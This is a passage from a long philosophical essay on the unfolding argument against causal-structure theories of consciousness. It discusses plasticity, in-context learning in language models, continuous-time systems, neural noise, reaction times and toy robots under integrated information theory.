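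These differences matter if a feedforward equivalent must respond identically to every physical intervention. P2 only requires the inputs and outputs to match, although the inputs include stimulation by electrodes and magnetic pulses. Removing a piece of the device is much harder to describe as an input, and by P4 we could not use the result to tell which device is conscious.

### Whether a perfect match has to be plastic

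Closer To Truth's summary includes the stronger argument that any system that tracks a plastic recurrent network indefinitely must itself have equivalent plasticity and a similar exchange with its environment. O'Reilly-Shah concludes that such a system would share the original's organisation, so it would not be the radically different system that the unfolding argument requires. He accepts that it would be conscious under his own theory.

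If plasticity means changing connections, the learning synapse is a counterexample to the claim that learning requires it. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the synapse's output is x × 1.5^N, where N is the number of earlier 1s. One unit with a self-loop can count N, and fixed connections can carry the count to the part that calculates the output. Until the counter reaches its limit, this device gives the same output as the synapse, using lasting memory but no changes to its connections.

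O'Reilly-Shah could reasonably answer that the counter does the job of a plastic connection, but then "plasticity" would just mean memory. The toggle would be plastic too, and the claim would be that only a system with unlimited memory can match another system with unlimited memory. This is true, but it doesn't show that the two must be organised alike.

Plasticity can even help someone who wants to remove loops. Consider a unit that is always on and connects to an output unit with a strength of either +1 or −1. The output unit is on when the strength is positive. Whenever an external input of 1 arrives, the connection changes sign:

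w(t+1) = w(t) × (1 − 2x(t)).

The output unit now behaves exactly like the toggle, with no time limit. The connection stores the memory, and no unit sends a signal back to itself or to an earlier unit.

How IIT would treat this device depends on what counts as one of its parts. In his essay *Do Or Do Not. There Is No Be*, O'Reilly-Shah points out that the theory can handle a changing brain by recalculating Φ whenever the connections change. If each calculation treats the present connection strengths as fixed, the device has a Φ of zero at every moment, because all the connections between its units run one way. On this approach, plasticity removes the horizon and leaves IIT as vulnerable to the unfolding argument as before.

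The alternative is to treat the physical mechanism that stores w as a separate unit. Its next value depends on its present one, so it has a self-loop, and the device becomes a cascade. A plastic network can also have loops between its parts that a diagram of its neurons leaves out. In the Hebbian synapse, w affects y, and y then affects w. Rewriting the rule as w(t+1) = w(t) × (1 + 0.5x(t)²) removes the loop between w and y and leaves only w's self-loop. Such a rewrite may be impossible in a larger network, especially if errors in the final output alter connections near the input.

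### Learning from context with fixed connections

Large language models can adapt without changing their connections. Developers set a model's connection strengths during training, and these normally stay the same while people use it. The model can still learn something new from its context, the text it is processing. If a prompt defines ten invented words, for example, the model can often translate a sentence that uses them. Researchers call this in-context learning.

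A small calculation shows how fixed connections can replace changing ones. Suppose a network has to learn that the pattern (1, 0) goes with the number 3 and the pattern (0, 1) goes with 5. A plastic network can multiply each pattern by its number and add the results to its connection strengths. Starting from zero, the strengths become:

3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 5).

When the pattern (0, 1) appears again, the network multiplies it by these strengths and gives 3 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5.

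A network with fixed connections can keep the two examples in its context instead. It compares the new pattern to each earlier one, which gives a match of 0 with the first and 1 with the second. It then multiplies each example's number by its match and adds the results, which again gives 5. The answers agree for any new pattern because both networks calculate the same sum in a different order. The second calculation is a simplified form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate one part of a text to another. Standard attention also rescales the matches so that they add up to 1, so it doesn't reproduce this learning rule exactly.

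In-context learning has limits that resemble those of unfolding. A context has a maximum length, though it may be very long, and text that no longer fits can't influence the answer unless something else preserves it. A new conversation starts without what the model learned in the last one.

A long window also does not guarantee that a model can use everything in it. The transformers that Merrill and Sabharwal trained in 2025 needed more layers to track longer series of rearrangements, where the result depends on the order. The learning synapse's strength is easier to track because it is a product of factors that a network can multiply in any order.

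Long answers create another complication because the software around the model adds each new word to the context, and the model processes the extended text before producing the next word. Earlier outputs can therefore affect later ones, so the model and its software together form a recurrent system. A one-word answer avoids this problem because the model processes the examples and the question and produces the answer in a single pass through its layers. The network then shows the effects of learning without changing its connections or using its own output as input.

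People also hear their own voices and read their own notes, but these loops run through the outside world and would not count as part of the brain under the unfolding argument. If a feedforward implant led a patient to speak, he would hear himself as he did before the operation. It is less clear whether the software that feeds a language model's words back to it belongs to the outside world or to the system.

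In-context learning shows that a network with fixed connections can do at least some learning while it runs. It doesn't show that a language model can learn everything a person can in the same period, let alone over a lifetime.

### Plasticity and the testing of theories

O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues also argue that plasticity makes theories of consciousness testable again. They use a framework from Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel, who generalised the unfolding argument in 2021. As Hoel (2026) explains in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the framework compares what a theory predicts a system experiences, based on data about its internal workings, with what an experimenter infers it experiences from its reports and other behaviour. A disagreement between the two counts against the theory.

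If a system's internal workings and reports are completely independent, someone can replace the system with one that works differently but gives all the same reports. The theory's predictions then change while the experimenter's inferences stay the same, so the theory fails. Hoel calls a replacement that has this effect in every case a universal substitution, and unfolding is one example. But if a theory's predictions can never differ from the experimenter's inferences, no result could count against the theory. Hoel calls this strict dependency and regards such theories as trivial. One example is the view that anything is conscious if it behaves as though it is.

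Lenient dependency lies between these extremes. The predictions must be able to disagree with the inferences, but there must be no universal substitution that makes them disagree everywhere. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues give plasticity as an example. What happens inside a learning brain affects its later reports, so a researcher can't swap in a static network and expect every later report to stay the same.

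For a finite experiment, though, she can do that with an unrolled network. Suppose a theory holds that consciousness requires connections that change during perception. It predicts that a person who learns to recognise a new face is conscious, and that a static network which unrolls the person's activity and connection strengths isn't. But the person and the network give the same reports at every stage of learning, so the theory faces the same dilemma that Doerig and colleagues posed for theories that require recurrence. The dependency that O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues describe is real only if the experiment can run longer than any permitted substitute, or if the rules exclude substitutes that keep a record of earlier inputs.

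Their conclusion is more modest than the language of the proofs suggests. They claim only that the unfolding argument doesn't prevent scientists from investigating whether recurrence, plasticity or process matters for consciousness, and they state that they haven't shown any of the three to be necessary for it.

In *Do Or Do Not. There Is No Be*, which he wrote alone, O'Reilly-Shah goes further and says the argument "doesn't apply" to systems with plasticity, and so not to biological brains. But brains run for a limited time, so a result about unlimited time doesn't exempt them. His *Computational Dynamic Monism* (2026) also proposes that consciousness consists of a process that plastic recurrent networks carry out over time. The proofs about feedforward networks don't support this separate thesis.

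### Hoel's case for continual learning

Hoel builds a larger argument on the contrast between static and learning systems. He argues that large language models have static substitutes that nobody could reasonably call conscious. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate the model's responses, and a lookup table can reproduce that network's. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not, it will conflict with the behavioural evidence, which is the same for both. If it implies that both are conscious, it is trivial, in Hoel's sense, because that conclusion can depend only on their behaviour.

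He thinks people escape this argument because they learn continually. He cites O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues' result that a static feedforward network can't be a universal substitute for a plastic recurrent one. But he notes that their proofs don't fully establish whether plasticity or recurrence prevents the substitution, or whether other kinds of substitute could replace learning systems. He proposes that theories based on continual learning avoid both failure and triviality.

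Whether a static substitute can match a learner depends on what counts as an input. If each question is a separate input, a learner has no single input-output function. The Hebbian synapse, for example, turns an input of 1 into 1 at first, then 1.5, then 2.25. A table with one entry per possible question would soon give wrong answers.

If the input is the whole history, the same synapse computes one fixed function. A three-step run with inputs of 0 or 1 has eight possible histories. The four that end in 0 give a final output of 0. The history 0, 0, 1 gives 1, the histories 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 both give 1.5, and 1, 1, 1 gives 2.25. A table with these eight entries, plus entries for the shorter histories at the first two steps, reproduces every output of the learning synapse without learning anything. Under Hoel's definition, a lookup table isn't conscious. A theory that bases consciousness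 on continual learning therefore has to treat the synapse and the table differently, although their outputs are the same.

Hoel's own theorem about computer programs leads to a similar difficulty. He points out that every computable function has a shortest program that computes it, and that this program can replace any other that does the same. If a learner follows a computable rule, the function from its input histories to its outputs is also computable, so the theorem covers it. Unlike the table, the shortest program might keep a running value for the connection strength, in which case it would arguably still be learning.

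Hoel admits that it is unclear whether a person has a well-defined input-output function, and whether anyone could build a static substitute for a human brain even in principle. He assumes both for most of his argument. For language models, he thinks such substitutes can be built with known methods. People and language models therefore differ in how easily their substitutes can be defined and built, and this difference would remain even if people stopped learning.

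The blog post *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* replies to Hoel mainly by challenging his assumptions. It objects that his argument works only if certain philosophical positions are false, including type-A materialism, the view that nothing about consciousness is left to explain once science has explained what a system does. It also questions Hoel's labeling of illusionist theories, which treat consciousness as a kind of illusion, as trivial. These objections would apply whether or not a static network can match a learner.

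Language models make the problem of defining an input especially clear. A model's answer depends on the whole conversation so far, which arrives one message at a time. A table that replaces the model therefore needs an entry for every possible conversation up to the maximum length. If that table is a fair substitute for a model that learns new words from its context, then a table with an entry for every possible human life up to 120 years seems to be a fair substitute for a person, since it would be vastly larger but equally static.

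## Continuous time, noise and the timing of responses

Every equivalent described so far works in discrete steps, including the table of all possible human lives. That suits a language model, which produces one word at a time. But a neuron's voltage changes continuously, so it has no next value and there are no steps to unroll.

### Cutting time into steps

A differential equation describes a continuous system by giving the rate at which its state changes:

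dx/dt = F(x(t), u(t)).

To unroll the system, a builder first has to divide time into short steps of length h. The simplest way, Euler's method, treats the rate of change as constant during each step:

x(t+h) = x(t) + h F(x(t), u(t)).

This rule has the same form as the rule of a discrete network, so the builder can make one copy per step. The unrolled network matches the Euler approximation exactly but the original system only approximately.

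Consider a model neuron whose voltage v decays towards zero according to dv/dt = −v/20, with time in milliseconds. If v starts at 1, its true value after 20 milliseconds is 1/e, or about 0.3679. With steps of one millisecond, Euler's method multiplies v by 0.95 at each step, so it produces the same gradually forgetting unit that had a 90-step window earlier. Other step lengths give the following results:

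| Step length | Copies needed for 20 ms | Voltage after 20 ms | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.1179 |
| 1 ms | 20 | 0.3585 | 0.0094 |
| 0.1 ms | 200 | 0.3670 | 0.0009 |

Reducing the error tenfold takes about ten times as many copies.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that simulating any network of biological neurons in steps like these introduces a loop from each neuron back to itself, even if the network is feedforward. Unrolling removes these loops along with the others.

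The builder has to divide the inputs into steps too. In the masking experiment that Doerig and colleagues use as an example, the first arrow appears for 14 milliseconds, which a network with 10-millisecond steps could represent only as 10 or 20. Hearing requires finer steps, because people can locate a sound using differences of about 10 microseconds between its arrival times at the two ears. A sound-processing implant with one-millisecond steps would lose these differences. Steps of 10 microseconds would preserve them, but each second would then require 100,000 copies instead of 1,000.

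The standard textbook limit on the error of Euler's method after a time T is:

error ≤ (hM / 2L) × (e^(LT) − 1).

M is the largest value of the second derivative of x, which measures how quickly the rate of change itself changes. L is a constant such that two states a distance d apart have rates that differ by at most Ld. For any fixed T, the builder can make the error as small as desired by choosing a small enough h.

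The exponential term covers the worst case and matters only if the system amplifies small errors. For the decaying voltage, with one-millisecond steps, the formula gives an upper limit of about 10²⁰ on the error after one second. The real error is practically zero, because by then both the true voltage and the approximate one have decayed to almost nothing.

### Using the delays between neurons

One can also remove the loops from a network of neurons without dividing time into steps. Neurons do not affect one another instantly, because a signal takes time to travel along a nerve fibre and cross a synapse.

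Suppose every signal takes at least one millisecond to reach another neuron. During the first millisecond of a run, any signal a neuron receives from another neuron was sent before the run began. The builder can supply these signals as a fixed recording. A first copy of the network, whose neurons respond to the recording and the external input but not to one another, therefore behaves exactly like the original for that millisecond.

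A second copy takes its signals from the first, with the same delays. It behaves correctly for two milliseconds, because any signal that reaches it in that time left the first copy within the first millisecond, when the first copy was still correct. A third copy behaves correctly for three milliseconds, and the thousandth matches the original for one second. Unrolling with one-millisecond steps also needs a thousand copies, but this construction keeps time continuous and so avoids the error from dividing it into steps.

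Each neuron in this network still has a voltage that depends on its own past, so the network is a cascade and not strictly feedforward. Some neurons have electrical connections that pass current almost instantly, and the builder would have to treat a group of neurons connected this way as a single unit. But where signals between neurons take time, continuous change does not prevent the builder from removing the loops between them.

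### A theorem about continuous systems

*Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems* (Funahashi and Nakamura, 1992) proves that continuous-time networks can approximate continuous systems for a limited time. The theorem applies to a system without external inputs whose state changes smoothly and stays within a bounded region from time 0 to time T. For any error ε > 0, a network exists whose output units stay within ε of the system's state throughout that period. The network has one output unit for each variable in the system, plus some number of hidden units.

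The proof starts from the theorem that a feedforward network can approximate any continuous function. Funahashi and Nakamura use such a network to approximate F, the rule that gives the system's rate of change, and then build the same calculation into the connections of a recurrent network. If the approximate rule is wrong by less than δ everywhere, the two states differ after a time t by at most:

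(δ / L) × (e^(Lt) − 1).

With L at 10 per second, keeping the state within 0.01 for one second requires a rule accurate to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and keeping it there for ten seconds requires one accurate to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

Like the 2006 theorem on which P2 partly relies, this one does not provide a feedforward equivalent, because the approximating network is itself recurrent. A newer theorem by Adrian Bishop (2025), a researcher at the Australian science agency CSIRO, covers systems with random inputs and has no time limit, but its approximating networks are also recurrent.

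### When small errors grow

In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's normal range of variation. If they grow at a rate of 10 per second, a difference of δ becomes δe^(10t) after t seconds, which is about 2 × 10⁴ times larger after one second and 3 × 10⁴³ times larger after ten. To follow the system's exact path for ten seconds, the builder must therefore make the initial error 3 × 10⁴³ times smaller, which takes about log₂(3 × 10⁴³) ≈ 144 extra bits of precision for every number in the state.

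The rate of 10 per second is only an illustration, and doubling it would double the number of bits needed. Storing these bits is not especially hard. The extra precision grows by about 14 bits per second of running time, and the number of copies also grows in proportion to running time, so the total size grows at least with the square of the running time. This is far slower than the exponential growth of a lookup table.

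Dividing time into steps seems to cause more trouble. The error in Euler's method is proportional to the step size h, so cancelling the growth would take 3 × 10⁴³ times as many steps. More accurate methods need far fewer. If the error is proportional to the fourth power of h, the builder needs about 7 × 10¹⁰ times as many steps. If it is proportional to the hundredth power, fewer than three times as many are enough, but each step takes much more calculation and the equations have to be very smooth.

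The starting state is a more serious difficulty. The builder would have to know every voltage in the brain to 43 additional decimal places, but a voltage has no stable value at that precision. Random thermal motion alone shifts a typical neuron's voltage by several microvolts, compared with about 100 millivolts for a nerve impulse, so only about the first four digits are stable.

At the same rate of growth, a thermal disturbance of 6 microvolts would reach 100 millivolts in about one second. If someone could return a brain to an earlier state and repeat its inputs, its detailed activity would differ from the first run after about that long. Neither a feedforward network nor the brain itself could reproduce the brain's exact path for ten seconds.

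### Matching probabilities

A defender of the unfolding argument can therefore require instead that, for each history of inputs, the equivalent network give every possible history of outputs the same probability as the brain does. If a person who sees a faint arrow answers "left" on 70% of trials, the network should do so too, but not necessarily on the same trials. A close match is enough for any practical experiment. An experimenter would need about 33,000 trials with each system to have an 80% chance of telling 70% from 71%.

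The probabilities must cover whole sequences of behaviour, because a person who guesses "left" can later remember having guessed it. Unrolling allows for this by giving each copy a random number r(t) as well as the usual input:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), r(t)).

The random number affects the state, which carries that effect to the later copies. But in the network built from signalling delays, several copies of a neuron represent the same neuron at the same moment, so they must all receive the same random disturbances.

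London, Roth and colleagues (2010) give evidence that the cortex is noisy in this sense in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex*. They recorded from the part of the rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, and estimated that one extra spike (nerve impulse) in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those spikes had the same effect, there would be about 17 million extra spikes after five rounds. Inhibition prevents such growth, but the first extra spike would still soon change the exact pattern of spikes.

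London and colleagues concluded that this amplification causes voltage fluctuations of a few millivolts that carry no information. They argued that for the brain to work reliably despite these fluctuations, the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire rather than on the exact timing of each spike. If so, a feedforward equivalent could get every spike wrong and still behave like the brain.

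Neurons can fire irregularly without being random. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a simulated network whose output neurons follow a deterministic rule. Their spike times still looked random and differed from trial to trial, even while the network was holding a memory and receiving no outside noise. Whether the variation comes from true randomness or from chaos makes little difference to someone building an equivalent network, as long as no experimenter can control the starting state precisely enough to repeat the same pattern.

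Some parts of the cortex are much more reliable. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from mice touching objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little as mathematically possible. Since a neuron cannot fire a fraction of a spike, one that averages 0.3 spikes per touch must have a variance of at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Purely random firing at the same average rate would give 0.3. An equivalent that added the same amount of noise everywhere would therefore be too erratic at this stage of processing.

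A single extra spike may also have effects that other neurons could use. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, researchers used light to trigger spikes in individual neurons of awake mice and recorded the activity around them. The disturbance spread widely, and the researchers could identify its source neuron despite large fluctuations in background activity. This complicates the claim that amplified disturbances are pure noise. An unfolded equivalent that accepts such stimulation as an input must reproduce the change in probabilities that one spike causes. But the mice were resting quietly, so the result does not show that one spike would change what an animal does.

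### A feedforward copy of one neuron

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tested how large a feedforward network has to be to copy a realistic continuous system. The system was a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron. Its differential equations describe how the voltage changes in each part of the neuron's branches as signals arrive at its synapses. The researchers gave the model random input spikes and trained feedforward networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire.

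The networks needed between five and eight layers to do this well. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units and read the last 153 milliseconds of input. Its AUC score was about 0.99, which means that if we pick one millisecond in which the model neuron fired and one in which it did not, the network gives the first a higher probability of a spike about 99% of the time.

Much of the depth was needed because of NMDA receptors, synaptic receptors whose effect depends strongly on the local voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

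The 153-millisecond window slides with the input, so the network can run indefinitely. The window works because the model neuron has fading memory. *Network Unfolding Algorithm and Universal Spatiotemporal Function Approximation* shows how to convert networks that have delays between their layers into ordinary feedforward networks that receive the whole recent history at once. It also finds that keeping the delays inside the network makes the network smaller.

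The seven-layer network has 896 units, not counting its delays, which is close to the 1,000 units per neuron considered earlier. So at least for one neuron, a feedforward copy of a continuous system can be fairly small. But a score of 0.99 still allows many errors. If a neuron fires once per second, it is silent for the other 999 milliseconds, and a network with this score would, on average, rank about ten of those as more likely to contain a spike than the millisecond that does. Some of the ten may be right next to the real spike, which would make those errors less serious.

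This study does not show what would happen if billions of such networks sent their errors to one another. It also compared the networks to a model neuron with fixed synapses, not to a living neuron, which learns and changes over longer periods.

A brain would still be recurrent if each neuron were replaced with a feedforward network, because the loops between neurons would remain. Unrolling those loops would require a copy of the whole network for each time step. With 896 units per neuron and one-millisecond steps, unrolling one second of a whole brain's activity would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ units.

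### Reaction times

The psychologist Marius Usher objects that matching inputs to outputs leaves out too much of what a network does. In a 2021 talk, *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, he argued that a recurrent network and its unfolded version may be equivalent only in the static functions they compute from input to output, and not in their temporal patterns or how they react when their structure is disturbed.

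The 1989 approximation theorem on which P2 relies concerns static functions and doesn't specify when an output appears. Timing matters in the masking experiment, where a participant presses a button to show which way the second arrow points. The participant responds faster if the first arrow pointed the same way, even without having consciously seen it. A function that only turns pictures into "left" or "right" could give all the correct answers without reproducing this difference in speed.

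However, we can include timing by giving the function a separate output for each step. Suppose a network adds up evidence and presses the button when the total reaches 6. The second arrow adds 1 at each step. If the first arrow pointed the same way, the total starts at 2, so the network responds at step 4. If it pointed the opposite way, the total starts at −2, so the network responds at step 8.

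In the first case, the outputs are "no press" for three steps and then "press". Whether a press occurs at a given step depends only on the inputs up to that step, so each output is a static function of a list of inputs. A temporal pattern of T steps is therefore a set of T static functions. The unrolled network computes all of them and gives each response at the same step as the original network.

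Other constructions can get the timing wrong. A general approximator that needs the complete input cannot respond before the end of the trial. One with 100 layers between its newest input and its output, each taking a millisecond, would delay every response by 100 milliseconds, which is a lot when people typically take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. An unrolled network avoids this delay because the newest input goes directly to the copy that holds the current state.

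Doerig and colleagues also give an example from video games, where timing is essential. A feedforward network and a recurrent one both achieved superhuman results on Atari games. At each step, the feedforward network received the last four frames together, which show which way a ball is moving. The example shows that a network without loops can act at the right time, but equal scores are weak evidence of equal input-output functions, since two players can reach the same score with different moves.

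### Stimulation in the middle of a process

Experimenters can also interrupt a process while it is going on, for example with a magnetic pulse to the head. Doerig and colleagues treat such a pulse as part of the input, so in the network that adds up evidence, we can write its effect as s(t):

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + s(t).

If the total starts at 0 and grows by 1 at each step, the network normally responds at step 6. A pulse that subtracts 3 at step 4 delays the response to step 9, but the same pulse at step 8 instead would come too late to affect the response.

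An unrolled network reproduces both results if each copy has an input for s(t). The pulse can reach all the copies at once, so it does not have to be directed to the right one. Copies that the current state has already passed through can no longer affect the response, and the pulse has no lasting effect on later copies because they will take their values from the state when it arrives.

But a network without this additional input could pass every ordinary test and fail as soon as someone used stimulation, so the builder has to decide in advance which kinds of stimulation to include. If there are 100 sites, and each may receive a pulse in any millisecond, each copy in the unrolled network needs 100 more input lines. A lookup table covering one second would need 2^100,000 times as many entries.

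It is also unclear what counts as the same stimulation for two different devices. A magnetic coil affects the neurons near it. If an experimenter held the same coil over a feedforward device, it would disturb whatever components were underneath, and the results might be nothing like those in a brain. To avoid this, the builder has to add a detector that converts the pulse into the signal s(t). The experiment then compares a brain that receives a pulse with a device that receives information about one. This is enough to match the experimenter's records of pulses and button presses, but Usher could fairly reply that the two systems have not undergone the same physical disturbance.

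Even cutting a connection can count as an input that multiplies the connection's strength in every copy and changes from 1 to 0. But if every possible change inside a system counts as an input, P3's distinction between behaviour and internal workings starts to disappear. An experimenter who can disable any part and observe the result is learning about the system's internal organisation. The claim that stimulation is just another input is therefore safest for a limited set of interventions both sides agreed on beforehand.

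### Fixed and variable computing time

Recurrent networks can also take longer on harder problems. Spoerer and colleagues' image classifier stops once the entropy of the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, a measure of its uncertainty, is low enough. With two possible answers, the entropy is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, 0.47 bits when they are 90% and 10%, and 0.08 bits when they are 99% and 1%.

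The classifier stops when the entropy falls below a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold makes it slower but more accurate. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain that one recurrent network can therefore replace several feedforward ones. An animal could use the same flexibility to react quickly to danger and take more time when accuracy matters.

Unrolling preserves this flexibility if every copy can produce a response. Suppose the probabilities for an image are 50% and 50% after the first copy, 90% and 10% after the second, and 99% and 1% after the third. The network responds after the second copy if the threshold is 0.5 bits, and after the third if it is 0.1 bits. Its response time varies with the image and the threshold, even though it has no loops and a fixed number of layers.

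The drawback is that many copies are often idle. If the hardest image takes eight steps and an average one takes three, five of the eight copies do nothing useful on an average image. They also waste energy unless something switches them off. An experiment that limits the time for each response also limits the number of copies.

Usher connects consciousness with flexible control of behaviour, which he thinks depends on interactions between top-down and bottom-up processes in the brain. Evidence for these interactions would show that the brain uses its loops for something important, but not that a sufficiently large network without loops must behave differently.

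### How long a moment lasts

Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, distinguish brief functional moments, in which the brain processes information unconsciously for up to a few hundred milliseconds, from experienced moments, which can last several seconds. Someone listening to the song "Hey Jude", for example, hears one word of that phrase before the other but experiences them together. Kent and Wittmann argue that theories such as IIT concentrate on the brief moments and cannot yet explain the longer ones. IIT calculates Φ at a single point in time, whereas an experienced moment includes many points.

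Kent and Wittmann describe unfolding as a change in space and not in time. The feedforward system has additional layers, but like the recurrent one it receives an input at one time and gives an output later. In their view, the assumption that time consists of separate moments is at the core of the dispute. They point out that Doerig and some of his colleagues have also argued that perception is discrete and that the experience of motion only seems to extend in time. Kent and Wittmann reply that this appearance is what a theory of consciousness has to explain.

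An experience that lasts a few seconds creates no new difficulty for P2. With one-millisecond steps, three seconds take 3,000 copies and five minutes take 300,000. By the time the word "Jude" arrives, the copy that holds the current state also holds a trace of "Hey", so the network can report hearing the phrase. Kent and Wittmann recommend experiments without a stimulus, in which people wait through an empty interval and judge how long it lasted. An unrolled network could also do this, because the signal that started the interval moves forward by one copy per step, and its position shows how much time has passed.

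Duration could still matter to a theory about physical organisation. Many of the same neurons in a brain can stay active throughout the three seconds, whereas the activity in an unrolled network passes through 3,000 copies, each of which holds the relevant state for only one millisecond. Kent and Wittmann suggest that IIT could calculate over an extended period instead of at a single instant, and such a measure might give very different results for the two systems.

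But no report could show that the new measure was right, because both systems would describe hearing one continuous phrase. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that IIT separates experience from reports so completely that we could no longer trust people's reports of their own experience. Yet IIT takes its axioms from such reports. The same problem would affect a version of the theory based on the feeling that time flows, since a feedforward network that matched a human listener would also report that feeling.

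## Versions of the argument that avoid the limits

The limits on time, size and learning are most severe for a feedforward copy of a whole human brain. Doerig and colleagues say their argument does not rely only on such copies. They also describe small robots and the replacement of a single brain area. A version from 2022 drops unfolding and has a computer simulate the brain instead. These versions avoid many of the limits, but each changes what the argument can show about people.

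### Two robots with the same behaviour

Doerig and colleagues say that unfolding provides a recipe for two small robots with exactly the same input-output function, one with a positive Φ and one with a Φ of zero. But the main recipe in their appendices starts with a feedforward network, inserts a recurrent device with a high Φ, and adds feedforward parts that cancel the device's effect on the output. Because this recipe adds loops rather than removing them, it uses the undisputed half of P2, that feedforward systems have recurrent counterparts, and the limits on unfolding don't apply to it.

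The circuit of two on/off variables from Kanai and Ma can serve as the device. Suppose a robot has a light sensor, u, and a motor, m, which must repeat whatever the sensor detected two steps earlier. In the relay robot, one unit copies the sensor and the motor copies that unit. In the loop robot, the sensor feeds into the circuit:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t).

Another unit, d, copies x one step later, and the motor comes on when y and d differ:

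m(t+2) = y(t+1) ⊕ d(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t) ⊕ x(t) = u(t).

The two copies of x(t) cancel, because the XOR of a value with itself is 0. If every unit starts at 0, the two robots behave identically at every step for any series of inputs. This is a closer match than the pair built by He and colleagues, which agrees only at one response delay. It uses two extra units, and the match has no horizon because the behaviour requires only two steps of memory. The loop keeps a trace of every flash indefinitely, but the trace never affects the motor.

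Under versions 3.0 and 4.0 of IIT, x and y together have a positive Φ because each depends on the other, while the relay robot's Φ is zero. The two robots' behavior can still match when some noise is added. If y takes the wrong value on a random 10% of steps, the motor is wrong two steps after each affected input, and a relay robot with the same error rate produces each series of movements with the same probability as the robot containing x and y. The example should therefore also work under the 2025 proposal, which assigns zero only to systems without randomness.

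The loop in the loop robot contributes nothing to the behaviour, but Doerig and colleagues have another recipe in which the recurrence does contribute. A fixed recurrent network (the reservoir) responds to the inputs, and a feedforward network is trained to produce the desired output from the reservoir's activity. Engineers normally design reservoirs to have fading memory, so a sliding-window network can match such a reservoir to any chosen accuracy indefinitely.

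These pairs show that behaviour does not determine Φ, but they are much weaker evidence about consciousness. Doerig and colleagues claim that experiments on one robot would support IIT and experiments on the other would refute it, but P1 bases the science of consciousness on people's reports, and a motor that repeats flashes of light does not report anything. As *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* points out, scientists cannot check whether a toy system is conscious as they check other predictions.

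Larger robots could at least produce words. Doerig and colleagues imagine a feedforward network that reports seeing a cat in a binocular rivalry experiment, and they insert a recurrent part with the structure that IIT associates with the smell of ham. They say that, according to IIT, the network then smells ham while it reports a cat. Michel (2021), in *If IIT is true, IIT is false (The Unfolded-Tononi Paradox)*, quotes a similar case from Herzog and colleagues, in which a robot experiences only the smell of coffee, whatever it reports. Herzog and colleagues add that, if IIT is true, people might be in the same position without being able to express it.

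A defender of IIT can reply that the experience belongs to the inserted part and not to the robot as a whole, since the feedforward parts lie outside the conscious system. Human brains also differ from these robots because, as far as anyone knows, recurrent activity in the brain helps to produce people's reports and nothing cancels its effects. The robots show that, under IIT, reports can be completely independent of experience, but they give no reason to think that this has happened in people.

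### The Atari players

Doerig and colleagues also point to two real systems. Mnih and colleagues trained a feedforward network to play Atari games in 2013, and Hausknecht and Stone matched its performance with a recurrent network in 2015. Doerig and colleagues call the two systems empirically identical "to a close approximation", but their only evidence is that the scores are similar.

Players with equal scores can make different moves, which lead to different screens, so their inputs differ too. The researchers trained the two networks separately to score points, without requiring one to copy the other's moves.

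Hausknecht and Stone's own results show a behavioural difference of the kind that P2 excludes. When they trained both kinds of network on complete images and then tested them with some of the images missing, the recurrent network's performance fell less. The recurrent network received one frame at a time instead of four and carried information forward in its own state.

A true equivalent of the recurrent player would not be hard to specify. At 15 decisions per second, a five-minute game takes 4,500 steps, so unrolling the trained network into 4,500 copies would reproduce every move and make the example a genuine case of unfolding.

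It would still not provide a conscious player and an unconscious one, because researchers run both kinds of network on ordinary computers. IIT applies to the hardware, and an ordinary computer reuses the same circuits for either network. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer as a whole would probably break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. Under IIT, then, neither Atari player is likely to have more than a trace of consciousness, and we can't use their scores to learn about a difference in consciousness between them.

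### A feedforward implant in a recurrent brain

The sound-processing implant is closer to human consciousness because the patient can talk about what she hears. It can also be fairly small if the circuit it replaces has a short memory.

The example assumes that the area exchanges only nerve impulses with the rest of the brain. If its neurons also release chemicals that spread into neighbouring areas, an implant that reproduces only the impulses would leave the neighbours without them. The builder could add the chemicals, and any other influence that crosses the boundary, to the implant's outputs. This would make the implant more complicated, but not impossible in principle.

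In a footnote, Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that their example implies "a certain level of functional isolation", which the sound-processing system may or may not have. They say the argument works regardless, because the whole brain can also be unfolded. But doing so brings back all the limits that replacing a single area was supposed to avoid. If changing synapses are included, unfolding a brain in one-millisecond steps for 80 years takes about 2.5 × 10²⁶ units.

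Even if the implant were completely isolated in the footnote's sense, it would still be part of a loop through the rest of the brain. Suppose the patient hears her name. The implant sends signals to areas that control attention, and those areas send signals back that make the implant respond more strongly to the speaker's voice. The implant has no internal loops, but its activity still influences its own later activity, so the brain with the implant is still recurrent by the ordinary definition of a recurrent network.

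The light sensor from Oizumi and colleagues is a very small example of this. Its unit P only copies the detector D, so P is already a feedforward component. Replacing P with an artificial relay would preserve the sensor's loop and its Φ of 1.

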